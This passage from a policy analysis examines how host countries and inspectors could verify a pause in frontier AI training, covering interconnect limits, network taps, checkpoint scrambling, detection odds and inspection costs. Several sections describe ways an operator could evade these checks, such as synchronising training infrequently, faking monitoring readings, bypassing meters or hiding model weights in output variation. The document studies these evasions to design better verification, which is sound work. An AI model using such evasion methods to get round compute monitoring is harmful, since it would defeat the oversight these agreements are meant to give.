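If all the links out of the site together carry much less than 1.6 Tbit/s, the site isn't exchanging full corrections for this model every ten seconds. The host can therefore rule out this way of continuing the run from traffic alone, without the operator's help, provided it knows about every link. It can't rule out low-communication training in the same way. Epoch AI's *how far can decentralized training over the internet scale* concludes that training even the largest models over ordinary internet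 connections is technically feasible, but that volunteers are unlikely to do it this decade because they won't gather enough chips. That obstacle doesn't apply to a halted project under split custody, which already has the chips.

A host also learns nothing from the cables about training that stays inside one building. The ally's 100,000 chips could finish the last tenth of the run in 29 days without sending any corrections to another site.

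### Limiting the links between chips

The verifier has to enter a building to deal with training inside it. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing the chips into small groups, with fast links within each group and very slow links out of it. The slow links can carry a customer's question and the model's answer but are too slow for training corrections. In their example, a group has 128 chips. If each chip ran at the speed assumed for the 400,000 chips, one isolated group would need about 62 years to finish the last tenth of the run.

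A host could not set up these interconnect limits alone. The operator would have to show how it had wired the building and accept equipment on the links. But it would not have to reveal its code or weights, because the equipment measures only the amount of data and works just as well when all of it is encrypted.

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested the idea under the supervision of MIRI's Aaron Scher. They measured the traffic between two rented computers with two AI chips each. Training two language models produced an average of 2 to 3 GB/s, while answering text questions produced about 10 kB/s. Generating images came closest to training, peaking at 700 kB/s. Generating short videos produced less traffic because the chips spend longer computing each one. These results suggest that a limit of 1 MB/s would allow all the tested inference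 and make training impractically slow.

They then tried to evade detection with DiLoCo, synchronising every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each synchronisation still caused a spike of 150 to 200 MB/s, which set off their alarm.

The paper acknowledges several weaknesses. The monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, so an operator could easily make it report false numbers. It took readings only every 15 seconds, so an operator could cheat by sending data between them until a separate alarm for total volume went off. Loading a permitted model onto the chips also broke the limit. The experiments did not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks and most of the computation is inference, or methods that adjust only a small fraction of the weights. Either might evade the limit.

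The right limit is also uncertain. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 chips serving DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, to customers would need about 1.4 MB/s, so a limit of 1 MB/s would interfere with permitted work. That limit may also be too loose, because the compressed exchange in the worked example is only 13 GB and could pass through a 1 MB/s link in under four hours. Nobody knows whether hundreds of small groups could train one large model well with such rare exchanges, and most of Google's tests used eight groups.

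Amodo, which builds prototype verification equipment, has moved the limit out of the operator's main software. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, its 2026 prototype uses a data processing unit, a network card with its own processor, to apply the limit to each tray of chips. This is a better place for the limit, but the verifier would still have to make sure that nobody had altered the card or run a cable around it.

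### Recording traffic and re-running the work

Measuring the amount of traffic can't show whether an inference job is the one the operator declared, but a network tap might, because it copies or records the data itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers taps on individual chips very difficult to install. Taps on whole servers or larger units are easier to install, but they show less of what happens inside them.

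Cankaya and colleagues propose one at the edge of the data centre, where all its traffic enters and leaves. It would work as follows:

1. Traffic from customers arrives encrypted, and a gateway inside the site decrypts it. The tap sits just behind the gateway, where the data is readable.
2. The tap overwrites the parts of each packet that could carry a hidden message, using random numbers to which both sides contribute. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that nobody can send a message through their timing.
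3. It computes a hash of the contents. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes and doesn't let anyone work backwards to the data. Only the hashes go to the verifier, and a passive optical splitter gives the operator a copy of the same signal, so that it can check that nothing else is leaving.
4. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator has to produce the data behind them in a separate secure facility, which re-runs the declared work and checks that the results match.

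The operator has to keep all the recorded data for as long as the agreement requires, but the verifier needs to check only a small sample. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. In the worked example, the compressed exchange would make up about 0.03 per cent of the outgoing data. If each hash covered the same amount of data, 3,200 checks would have about a 66 per cent chance of sampling some of it, and 10,000 checks about 96 per cent. These odds are much better than a host could get by looking at encrypted traffic from outside.

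A cheat might still hide data in the model's answers. Re-running a job doesn't always give exactly the same output, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the tolerated differences could conceal about 0.1 bits per token. At a site with 200,000 fully occupied chips, that is 40 Mbit/s, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in under three days. For the ally's 100,000 chips it would be 20 Mbit/s, a fifth of what the compressed exchange needs. Chips that are answering customers can't train at the same time, so this channel poses a greater risk of a finished model being stolen than of a training run continuing across several sites. Some developers have begun to use software that produces identical results every time, which would mostly close the channel.

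The greater limitation for a pause is that the tap covers only data leaving the building, so it doesn't directly prevent a secret run inside. Cankaya and colleagues would add taps on the internal network to address this. They also assume that someone is watching the site well enough to rule out any other way for data to leave. A host is well placed to do this because it can look for buried cables and radio signals both inside and outside the fence.

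Both sides also have to trust the computers that re-run the work. Scher and Thiergart say a mutually trusted data centre would be hard to achieve. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes repeating the work on two sets of machines, one supplied by each side, and comparing the results under controlled conditions. Neither side then has to trust the other's chips. In the full working paper, the machines have no outside connection and re-run only random samples of the work.

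Little of this exists yet. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the edge tap in software at about 39 Mbit/s, while a typical data centre link carries 100 Gbit/s. They think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Amodo has built prototype taps, and its *Network Traffic Hashing* describes tests of how fast different processors can hash the traffic. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists basic open questions about taps on the internal network, such as whether a split optical signal would be strong enough to use without amplification. About 40 people attended a workshop in Berkeley and mostly agreed on the general design, which combines taps with a secure cluster for re-running computations. Cankaya's account of the workshop, *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, describes the field as tiny and short of people and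 money.

Harack and colleagues do not think rules about computation in data centres are verifiable today, but they expect that they could become so with about five years of serious effort. In this estimate, they already assume that training across many sites works almost as well as training at one.

### What the host could learn or steal

The access that lets a host check whether training has halted also exposes the project's secrets. In the usual method of multi-site training, every site has a complete copy of the model. Splitting the cluster among four allied countries would therefore put a copy in each, and a thief would need to break into only one site. Encryption does little to protect a copy in use, so a host with physical access and a capable intelligence service could try to extract the weights from the machines.

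The host can learn about a training run even from traffic it can't decrypt. If a site sends 2 TB at a time, the host can guess that the model has about a trillion parameters. The gaps between exchanges suggest how often the developer synchronises, and a sudden change may mean that the developer has found a better method. An operator could hide these patterns with dummy traffic, but then the host couldn't use them as evidence of a halt. Taps inside the gateway reveal more, since they handle customers' questions and the model's answers in readable form.

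Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, and propose addressing it with a jointly verified data centre, separate from the sites that do ordinary work. Both sides would examine its hardware and software beforehand. The operator would then bring in the records the verifier had selected and whatever was needed to re-run them. The verifier would learn only whether the job matched the declaration, without seeing the weights, code or customer data.

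This would protect secrets from the verifier, but only partly from the host, because the training sites would still be on the host's soil and contain working copies of the model. To protect those copies, the operator would need locked rooms, tamper-proof enclosures and its own guards, each of which would also make it harder for the host to see what was going on. Harack and colleagues discuss putting the jointly verified data centre on neutral ground, which makes sense because it would receive some of both sides' most sensitive data.

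### What custody adds to an inspector's access

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose a way to avoid most of this equipment by accepting the loss of secrecy. The United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips were doing, but couldn't change anything. They could also visit the data centres and question employees. Choussat and Khoja argue that this needs no new technology, because companies already keep such records for their own use.

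The proposal accepts that inspectors from a rival country would learn trade secrets, but argues that states can steal most of these anyway through hacking, bribery and the constant movement of staff. This argument is more convincing for research methods, which employees can remember, than for model weights, which someone has to copy from a protected system. Inspectors could do much of their work without access to the weights, so the proposal might expose less of the model than a foreign data centre would.

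The invited inspector can judge what the chips are computing better than the host can. On day 65, an inspector at the company could use logs from all four sites to look up the job, see when it ended, find out where the checkpoint went and check whether anything had started from it since. The ally's government would see one building still using 270 MW and exchanging encrypted data with the outside world.

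The inspector's weakness is that the company produces the records. Choussat and Khoja think unapproved training would be extremely difficult to hide from people with such broad access, but nobody has tested this against a government that was helping the company deceive them. A host's meters could catch some deceptions, such as logs that show half the chips idle while the site draws full power. But invited inspectors could install meters too, since the measurements don't depend on which country the building is in. Scher and Thiergart observe more generally that greater access can often replace technology that isn't ready.

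Custody does change what happens when the owner stops cooperating. A government that wants to resume training can expel foreign inspectors from its own territory, and their cameras and meters can stop working the same day. Choussat and Khoja respond that the other side could then slow the work down with export controls, sabotage or cyberattacks. If the chips are on a host's territory, the owner can dismiss the inspectors it invited but has no authority over the host's police or grid company. The host can keep measuring power use and network traffic, and it can prevent anyone from removing the chips.

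The host can also cut off the electricity. If the site has no generators, or the host controls their fuel, this would give the ally on day 65 a much firmer answer than any of its measurements, as would withholding Plan A's "continue" messages. But it would also stop all the permitted work at the site, so a host could hardly use it as a routine check.

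## When the hosts' reports prove a halt

On day 65 of the example run, the project announces a halt, and its rival wants to know whether training has stopped at all four sites. Each host can describe only its own site. But if the run can't continue without a particular site, an honest host who finds that site idle can confirm that the whole run has stopped, whatever the other hosts say or conceal. This is the main argument for using split custody to verify a pause, and it depends on how the project has divided the model among the sites.

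### Sites that a run can't do without

Most multi-site training can lose any one site without stopping for long. If complete copies of the model synchronise after every step, losing a site stalls the run. But *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes "elastic" methods that regroup the machines that still work, and its simulations assume that regrouping takes tens of seconds. The other three sites could then finish the last tenth of the run in about 10 days.

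Asynchronous training avoids even this brief stall, unless the operator chooses otherwise. The operator sets a quorum, the number of groups of chips that must contribute before the central program updates the model. Google DeepMind compared a quorum of all eight groups with a quorum of one, using chips of different speeds. When the program waited for all eight, the chips did useful work 84 per cent of the time. With a quorum of one and a short grace period for slower groups, they did useful work 100 per cent of the time, and the model scored about as well.

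A project could therefore make all four sites necessary by setting the quorum to four. But the operator sets the quorum in its own software and gains speed by lowering it. Hosts who wanted to rely on the quorum would have to inspect the running software, and they would learn far more about the run that way than by seeing that a building is idle.

Some developers want training runs in which no site is necessary. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, describes training by networks of paid strangers, and requires that any machine can leave or join without disrupting the work. As a result, no single party can halt the model, which is the "No-Off Problem" of the title. Long still expects such networks to reduce risk overall, because they are more open than a private company. But during a pause, no participant could vouch that such a run had halted,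 because it could continue without them.

A project can make every site necessary more robustly by dividing the model itself among them. Suppose each of four sites holds a quarter of the model's layers, the successive stages through which an input passes. The first site processes a batch of examples and sends its results to the second, which processes them and sends its results to the third, and so on. The corrections travel back along the same route. If the third site stops, the fourth receives nothing and the first two get no corrections, so no site can train. Engineers call this pipeline parallelism. Long cites a test in which a billion-parameter model trained about 20 per cent more slowly this way, over links of 500 MB/s, than in an ordinary cluster.

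*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a training pipeline in which no participant ever holds the whole model. The motive is commercial, since people who lend computers for training can charge for the resulting model only if nobody can take a copy. The design also gives copies of each stage to several participants, so that training continues if one drops out. A project under split custody would have to give up that protection, because training could continue without a host if another host had a copy of its stage.

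It would lose training time in exchange. If each site worked 99 per cent of the time and failures were independent, all four would be working together only 96 per cent of the time. The owner would also give each host the power to stop the run at will. A government that expects to train for years before any pause might well refuse.

### Checkpoints held at each site

The interrupted run is saved as a checkpoint, so a host has to vouch for files as well as machines. When every site holds a complete copy of the model, each can save a complete checkpoint. In the asynchronous system, a group of chips that has been offline for a long time routinely copies the current state from another group and rejoins. On day 65, each of the four sites may therefore hold everything the project needs to finish. An honest host can lock up or destroy the files on its own soil, but it can't vouch for what happens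 to the files at the other three sites.

With a divided model, each site's checkpoint contains only a quarter of the weights. If a host holds the only copy of its quarter, and guards it, nobody can resume the run. Holding the only copy would also remain evidence of a halt for longer than a power reading, which covers only the moment of measurement. But engineers make backups, because without them a fire at any site would destroy 65 days of work. If even one backup existed without the host's knowledge, the host could no longer guarantee that the run can't resume.

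Long and colleagues have a method that makes old backups nearly useless. At the boundary between two sites, the data leaves the first through a matrix of weights, V, and enters the second through another, U. Every so often, the system picks a random invertible matrix T and changes both sides:

V becomes VT, and U becomes T⁻¹U.

The product is still VU, so the model behaves exactly as before, and the system then discards T. But suppose someone has the first piece as it stood after one change and the second as it stood after three. Joined together, they give

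V T₁ T₃⁻¹ T₂⁻¹ T₁⁻¹ U,

in which the random matrices no longer cancel, and the model produces nonsense.

On models with about half a billion and one billion parameters, 10,000 such changes left performance almost unchanged, and the method added 1.6 per cent to training time. An attacker who joined pieces from different times and then retrained the result needed at least 60 per cent of the data needed to train from scratch. If that ratio held for the example run, a project with three current quarters of a checkpoint and one outdated quarter would need about 58 days on its remaining 300,000 chips, compared with 10 days from a complete checkpoint.

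Long and colleagues designed this against outsiders who control a small fraction of the machines. In a pause, the suspect is the owner, whose software runs at all four sites and could save all four quarters of the model at the same moment, so the pieces would fit together. The hosts would have to stop the owner from exporting the model by controlling storage and outgoing data at each site throughout the run, long before anyone announces a halt.

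| How the sites share the model | What one honest report of an idle site proves | What the other three sites could do |
|---|---|---|
| A complete copy at each, combined after every step | The run has stalled until the operator regroups | Finish in about 10 days |
| A complete copy at each, with a quorum of one | Only this site has stopped | Finish in about 10 days |
| A quarter at each, with no other copy | The whole run has stopped | Nothing, without rebuilding the missing quarter |

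Only in the last arrangement can one host confirm that the run has stopped everywhere, and no published plan for split custody proposes that arrangement. In the others, the rival needs a report from every site where the run could continue.

### Adding up imperfect reports

Hosts will miss things, and some may lie. A simple model shows how much having several reports can compensate for this. Its figures are illustrative because nobody has measured how often a host would notice forbidden training.

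Suppose each honest host has a probability q of detecting and reporting training at its site, independently of the others. The forbidden run uses m sites, and c of them are under hosts who collude with the violator and report nothing. All the honest hosts miss it with probability (1 − q) multiplied by itself m − c times, so the chance that at least one reports it is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^(m − c).

If each honest host has a 50 per cent chance of catching a breach (q = 0.5), four of them together catch a four-site breach 94 per cent of the time. In the allied layout, the suspected country hosts one of the four sites, so at most three hosts are honest witnesses.

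| Where the run continues | Honest hosts who could notice | Days to finish | Chance of a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sites, all hosts honest | 4 | 7 | 94% |
| Four sites, one belonging to the violator | 3 | 7 | 88% |
| Four sites, two hosts colluding | 2 | 7 | 75% |
| One site under an honest host | 1 | 29 | 50% |
| The violator's own site | 0 | 29 | 0% |

A violator who can wait three more weeks will choose the option in the last row. Extra hosts improve the odds only if they leave the violator with too few chips at home to be worth using, or if the model is split so that the home site is useless on its own.

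The same reasoning applies when hosts report nothing, as they mostly would during a successful pause. Suppose the rival initially sees a 10 per cent chance that the run is continuing at all four sites. If four honest hosts then report nothing, that chance falls below 1 per cent. If the rival instead suspects training only at the violator's own site, the lack of reports from the other hosts leaves the chance at 10 per cent.

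The 94 per cent figure also assumes that each host has one chance to notice the training, whether it lasts a week or a month. That suits a host watching for a single event, such as traffic restarting on a link. A host who relies on random checks has more chances the longer the training continues. The training takes seven days on four sites and 29 days on one, so either way it needs the equivalent of about 29 days at one site. If each host has a fixed chance of noticing each day, and that adds up to 50 per cent over 29 days, the four-site breach also has a 50 per cent chance of discovery. Using more sites then shortens the training without raising the violator's risk of discovery.

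### False alarms

More hosts also means more mistakes. If each site produces a false alarm in 2 per cent of months, one site has at least one false alarm in about 22 per cent of years. For four sites, the figure is

1 − 0.98⁴⁸ ≈ 62 per cent,

because four sites over 12 months give 48 chances for an error.

Most reports of a violation could be false even if each host is usually right. Suppose forbidden training takes place at a site in 1 per cent of months, and the host reports it half the time but also makes a false report in 2 per cent of the other months. In 10,000 months there would be 50 true reports and 198 false ones. Only about a fifth of the reports would be correct, so a government could not treat a single report as proof of a violation.

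The inspectorate could wait until two hosts raised an alarm in the same month. Two or more false alarms would then coincide in only about 3 per cent of years. But the chance of catching a four-site breach would fall from 94 to 69 per cent, and a breach at a single site could never meet the requirement. The rule would therefore encourage the violator to keep its breach to one site, which already suits it best.

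A better response is to investigate each alarm before punishing anyone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, sets out increasingly severe steps for ambiguous findings. The verifier first asks for clarification, then concentrates its checks on the suspicious site, then requests more intrusive access. In an extreme case, it may demand a temporary shutdown of some or all of the suspect's clusters, and the other parties may impose a partial penalty. The early steps are mild enough to take even if the alarm proves false, but a shutdown is too disruptive for that.

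Some ambiguity in the hosts' reports is worth tolerating. In the 1980s arms control debates, American officials wanted systems that gave unambiguous evidence about Soviet compliance. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, used a simple model to argue that a more ambiguous system may deter violations better and cause fewer false alarms. This is a reason to have hosts under split custody hand over their meter readings along with their opinions. A yes or no would be easier for politicians to handle, but an inspectorate with the readings could see which alarms were borderline and compare them across sites.

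### When the hosts share a weakness

The calculation treats the hosts' mistakes as independent, which is probably its least realistic assumption. All four sites run the same owner's software, so a trick that fools one host may fool the others. Suppose the owner has a way of disguising training that is equally likely to work at all four sites or fail at all four. Each host still has a 50 per cent chance of noticing, but the four together now have only a 50 per cent chance as well.

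Shared equipment creates the same problem. If the four hosts buy their sensors from one supplier, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the violator has corrupted that supplier, the chance of catching a four-site breach falls from 94 to 84 per cent. Adding more hosts with the same sensors could not raise it above 90 per cent. Scher and Thiergart assume that states might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification. A violator with that much money would look for a component that every host uses.

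A fault in shared equipment can also produce matching false alarms. A bad software update might make all four sensors report training on the same day, and the two-alarm rule would then give the inspectorate false confidence that training had occurred.

Using different suppliers would help, but Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple device designs, which each side has examined, so that nobody fears a hidden function for spying or sabotage. A second supplier's design would double the work of examining them. The two designs would presumably also need to measure different things, such as power and network traffic, since two brands of power meter would both miss a trick that keeps the power draw constant. Baker and colleagues make a similar case for combining verification methods.

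### Allies and rivals as witnesses

A host's report also has to persuade others, who may doubt it if the host is an ally of the project's owner. An ally might notice training and say nothing because it expects a share of the benefits, depends on the owner for its defence, or fears that exposing the breach would end the agreement. The proposals don't address this possibility in detail, but it could matter more than the quality of the sensors.

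In the allied layout, the three hosts are allies of the owner. If each would cover up a breach half the time, deciding separately, the chance that at least one of them reports a four-site breach falls from 88 to 58 per cent. If they decide together, as allies under pressure might, it falls to 44 per cent. A rival government that expects all three to stay quiet will put the chance at zero and learn nothing from their silence.

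A rival host, by contrast, wants to catch the owner and will probably watch as closely as it can. Baker and colleagues rely on the same incentive when they suggest that a country with weak intelligence services could trust the United States to check on China, and China to check on the United States. But a rival may also gain from a false accusation. It could use one to demand access to secret equipment, shut down profitable permitted work, or justify leaving the agreement. At 2 per cent a month, honest mistakes produce about one alarm a year across four sites, but a hostile host can raise as many as it likes.

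| Host | If it reports that its site is idle | If it reports that its site is training |
|---|---|---|
| Ally of the owner | Weak evidence, since it may be covering for the owner | Strong evidence, since it is hurting its own side |
| Rival of the owner | Strong evidence, since it would gain from a violation | Weak evidence, since it may want an excuse |

A rival is therefore the better witness for proving a halt. If China hosted an American site and confirmed that it was idle, sceptics in Beijing would have little reason to suspect a cover-up. But if two rivals hosted each other's sites and both were cheating, each could ignore training at the sites on its soil, and third countries would hear only reassuring reports.

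A hostile host can also obstruct without accusing anyone. It could delay inspectors' visas, interrupt the power to a sensor, or insist that the evidence is never good enough. Van der Vink and Paine describe how opponents of a nuclear test ban misrepresented the uncertainty in American monitoring and presented it as a fatal flaw. A government that wanted to resume AI training could use a host's honest error rate in a similar way.

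### Evidence that doesn't rest on the host's word

If automatic sensors send their readings straight to the inspectorate, the host has less opportunity to lie. But both sides would have to trust the sensors, which sit among the owner's machines on land the host controls. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, a paper on work at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes a solution to a similar problem in nuclear arms control. The solution chains together two or more separate systems for authenticating the data, and each party needs to trust only the part it supplied.

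In an AI data centre, the owner, the host and the inspectorate might each examine a power meter and add a sealed device containing a secret key. Each reading would pass through all three devices, and each device would attach a code that depends on the reading and the device's key. Anyone who altered a reading would have to produce three new codes, so a forgery would require all three parties to cooperate. The readings would remain visible, so the owner could confirm that the meter isn't sending out anything else.

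The Sandia scheme also lets outside arbiters check that the data is authentic. This helps protect against false accusations, because a host that claimed to have seen a surge in power would have to produce a reading with valid codes. For agreements with many parties, Draelos's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommends public-key authentication, in which the sensor signs the data with a secret key and anyone can check the signature with a published key.

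Authentication protects only the data. The Sandia paper assumes that the measuring system is sound and deals with later forgery, alteration or replay. The owner could still run a cable around the meter. A rival host trying to frame the owner could connect other machines behind it, and the meter would then sign an accurate reading of a faked load. Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes two further protections for nuclear test-ban stations. The equipment sits in a locked vault or building with a switch that registers intrusion, and analysts compare each station's signals with those from the rest of the network.

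The comparison between stations works partly because many of them can detect the same explosion. AI hosts can compare records in a similar way only when a run spans several sites, because a second host has no record of training inside one building. If one site sends 2 TB to another, both hosts' records should show it at about the same time, and the other host's authenticated record would contradict an accuser who invented the transfer.

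Automatic reporting also makes it harder for an allied host to withhold a report. The host would have to break a seal or cut the connection, and the inspectorate would notice the missing signal. The host's own opinion then matters much less than whether it is willing to protect the equipment.

Someone must still settle disputes. Baker and colleagues note that arms control specialists favour a permanent commission of experts, which can deal with ambiguous findings before they lead to accusations. An inspectorate independent of both rivals would be less likely to use an investigation to steal secrets, but it might take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence services. Baker and colleagues suggest one compromise, a national verification office that hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews.

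Interviews could be more useful under split custody than at a single national site. Large AI projects involve many people who could be interviewed. Baker and colleagues count 287 credited contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models. A project with foreign sites would also employ local technicians, whose families and jobs the owner might be unable to threaten. They could speak more freely than employees in the owner's country, at least if their own government wanted them to. But as AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will know enough to report anything.

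### Declared clusters and hidden ones

All these reports concern sites that the hosts know about. Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into four parts, and split custody helps with some much more than others:

- Confirming that declared work took place as described. Hosts can compare the operator's account with their meters and protect the equipment that records traffic.
- Confirming that the declared work follows the rules. Once the verifier has an accurate description of the work, the country where it took place makes little difference.
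- Confirming that known clusters aren't doing additional, undeclared work. This is where a host's continuous access helps most.
- Confirming that there are no undeclared clusters. A host can search only its own territory, and a violator will probably hide chips at home.

A host has one advantage in the last task, because a government that inspected a declared data centre during construction could look for hidden rooms where undeclared chips might sit. Exchanged custody might also simplify the search if it covered every large cluster. Someone would still have to find any big AI data centre that a country kept at home, but its existence would be a violation whatever it was computing.

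A violator will choose the method the verifier is least likely to detect. Baker and colleagues therefore rate the whole system by its weakest part, leaving aside the possibility of combining several small violations. If the hosts had a 94 per cent chance of detecting forbidden work at declared sites, but the inspectorate had only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden cluster, a careful violator would use a hidden cluster and face a 20 per cent risk of detection, which adding hosts at the declared sites would not change.

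Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reach a similar conclusion by asking which controls fail first as dangerous AI needs less computation. They expect the search for hidden capacity to become unworkable first, because small data centres look like ordinary buildings. They expect monitoring of known facilities to remain workable, because inspectors can shut a facility down completely as a last resort. They also compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that most of the attention went to controlling known facilities, which is also the part of the problem that split custody addresses.

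Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of advanced AI chips have no known owner. They use Epoch AI data in which 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips have an identified corporate owner, 1.12 million are attributed to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Most of the chips with no known owner are probably in legitimate use, but a violator would need only a small share of them.

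Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. At the speeds assumed in the example, one hidden site of that size would take about 290 days to finish the last tenth of the run from a smuggled checkpoint. Ten such sites using low-communication training could finish it in about 29 days, if splitting the work did not slow them down. Meanwhile, the four hosts could truthfully report that every declared site was idle.

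Tracking every new chip from the factory would stop this hidden stock from growing. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the search for hidden chips would then matter mainly when the agreement began. Hosts could help by opening their customs records and letting inspectors search their territory, but any country in the agreement could do the same, whether or not it hosted a data centre.

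## How many sites an inspectorate must cover

Some inspection costs rise with the number of sites, because each declared site needs people and equipment to watch it, but others depend on the number of chips, wherever they are. The objection that split custody makes inspection more expensive by spreading a project over more sites is therefore only partly right.

### Costs per site and costs per chip

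For each new site, an inspectorate has to compare the building with its plans, install sealed cameras and meters, and obtain security clearance for everyone who will go inside. This takes nearly as much work for a site with 10,000 chips as for one with 100,000. Each site also adds travel. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any monitored cluster from an international airport within 12 hours.

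Access agreements depend more on the number of host states than on the number of sites. A single agreement can cover a dozen sites in one state, but if those sites were spread across a dozen states, each state would need its own agreement, or all of them would have to ratify a shared one.

Counting chips, sealing servers and fitting monitoring hardware take about the same effort whether 400,000 chips are in one building or twelve. Re-running samples of declared work needn't take more effort with extra sites either, because the sample size depends mainly on the share of false records the inspectorate wants to catch.

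Suppose, for illustration, that an inspectorate needs ten people per site plus one for every 10,000 chips. The 400,000 chips would need 50 people at one site, 80 at four sites and 160 at twelve. Tripling the number of sites from four to twelve would therefore double the staff.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, roughly estimates that inspecting AI chips with built-in verification mechanisms would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear non-proliferation, or less. This includes both funding the inspections and interrupting the data centres' work. The estimate covers only rules on large-scale development in data centres and leaves out the cost of developing the mechanisms.

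Inspectors could also sample chips instead of buildings, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes. The method has four steps:

1. At random moments, each chip saves a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory.
2. The owner keeps records of its training runs that are detailed enough to show which run produced each fingerprint.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the fingerprints.
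4. A single fingerprint from a forbidden run, or one that the owner can't explain, exposes the breach.

Suppose a breach uses a fraction φ of the chips for T days, and each chip saves f fingerprints a day on average. If the breach fits within one inspection period, the number of chips that inspectors must examine to catch it with probability p is

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − φ(1 − e^(−fT))).

If the violator resumes the example run at one of four sites, it uses a quarter of the chips for 29 days. With one fingerprint per chip every ten days, the rate assumed in the paper, examining nine of the 400,000 chips would give a 90 per cent chance of catching the violator.

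If there are twelve sites and the violator uses one, it has only a twelfth of the chips, so it needs 87 days. Inspectors then have to examine about ten chips a month. Spreading the chips across more sites barely changes the workload because a violator with fewer chips is exposed to inspection for longer.

Spreading chips across more sites does increase travel. Inspectors checking nine randomly chosen chips across four sites would have to visit nearly all of them, while checking ten chips across twelve sites would mean visiting about seven. They could avoid these visits if the operator removed the storage drives from the selected servers and sent the servers to a neutral site. An owner that doesn't want foreign inspectors in its data centres might prefer this anyway.

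The inspectors' workload depends much more on the number of chips than on the number of sites. For a run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, inspectors would have to examine 60 chips a year if the owner had 100,000, and about 6,000 a year if it had 10 million. These figures assume that chips keep reliable fingerprints, which would require new firmware, and that inspectors can recognise altered chips.

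### Visiting four sites or twelve

Without such fingerprints, inspectors have to visit the buildings and find out what is running there. Suppose there is a breach at one of N sites, and each month inspectors visit n different sites chosen at random. If a visit to the right site always uncovers the breach, each round of visits finds it with probability n/N, and k rounds find it with probability

1 − (1 − n/N)^k.

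An inspectorate that makes four visits a month, each to a different site, will always find a breach that lasts all month if there are only four sites. With twelve sites, it has a one-in-three chance each month, so it needs six months to reach 90 per cent confidence of finding the breach, if the breach lasts that long.

| Sites | Staff, on the assumed figures | Chance that four visits find the breach in a month | Months to reach 90% confidence | Days for one site to finish the run |
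|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100% | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 80 | 100% | 1 | 29 |
| 12 | 160 | 33% | 6 | 87 |
| 24 | 280 | 17% | 13 | 174 |

Six months is too slow in this example, because one of twelve sites could finish the last tenth of the run in 87 days. Three monthly rounds of four visits would catch that site only about 70 per cent of the time. Visiting seven of the twelve sites each month would raise the chance to 93 per cent. Tripling the number of sites therefore takes less than twice as many visits, again because each site has fewer chips and needs longer to finish.

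Even monthly visits to every site leave gaps. If inspectors come on the second day of one month and near the end of the next, the site goes uninspected for about eight weeks, nearly twice as long as one of four sites would need to finish the run. Even with only four sites to cover, the inspectorate would sometimes have to return to a site within days.

Real inspectors would also sometimes miss forbidden training. If they recognised it on only half their visits to the site where it was happening, four visits a month across twelve sites would take 13 months to give 90 per cent confidence of detecting it. The same number of visits across four sites would take four months. Improving the inspectors' instruments could therefore help as much as reducing the number of sites.

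### Observers who stay

An inspectorate doesn't have to choose sites at random if it has someone at every site. It could also keep resident observers at eight of the twelve sites and cover the other four with four visits a month.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, as Scher and colleagues point out. The same arrangement at twelve AI sites would take 24 people, but two people can't watch a site day and night. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes about five people per site, allowing for leave and illness, or 60 for twelve sites. Sealed cameras could cover the nights more cheaply, and the resident inspectors could check that nobody had moved or blocked them.

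The number of observer teams rises faster than the number of sites if every party insists on its own observers. If four countries host one site each, and each posts a team at every other country's site, they need 12 teams. Twelve hosts would need 132. Using one mixed team from the inspectorate at each site would reduce the 132 to 12, but each government would then have to rely partly on other countries' nationals.

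Under split custody, each site's host country already observes it without sending officials abroad. A project hosted only by allies would still need foreign observers to convince a rival. Exchanged custody could be cheap to staff, especially if each side had only one or two large sites, because the rival's own officials are already near the site.

### When splitting adds no sites

The open national sites and allied hosts arrangements both split the example project into four sites of 100,000 chips each. If the allied data centres already exist, an agreement covering them adds no buildings, but the inspectorate has to deal with four governments instead of one. The number of sites rises if the owner builds new sites abroad and keeps the old ones running.

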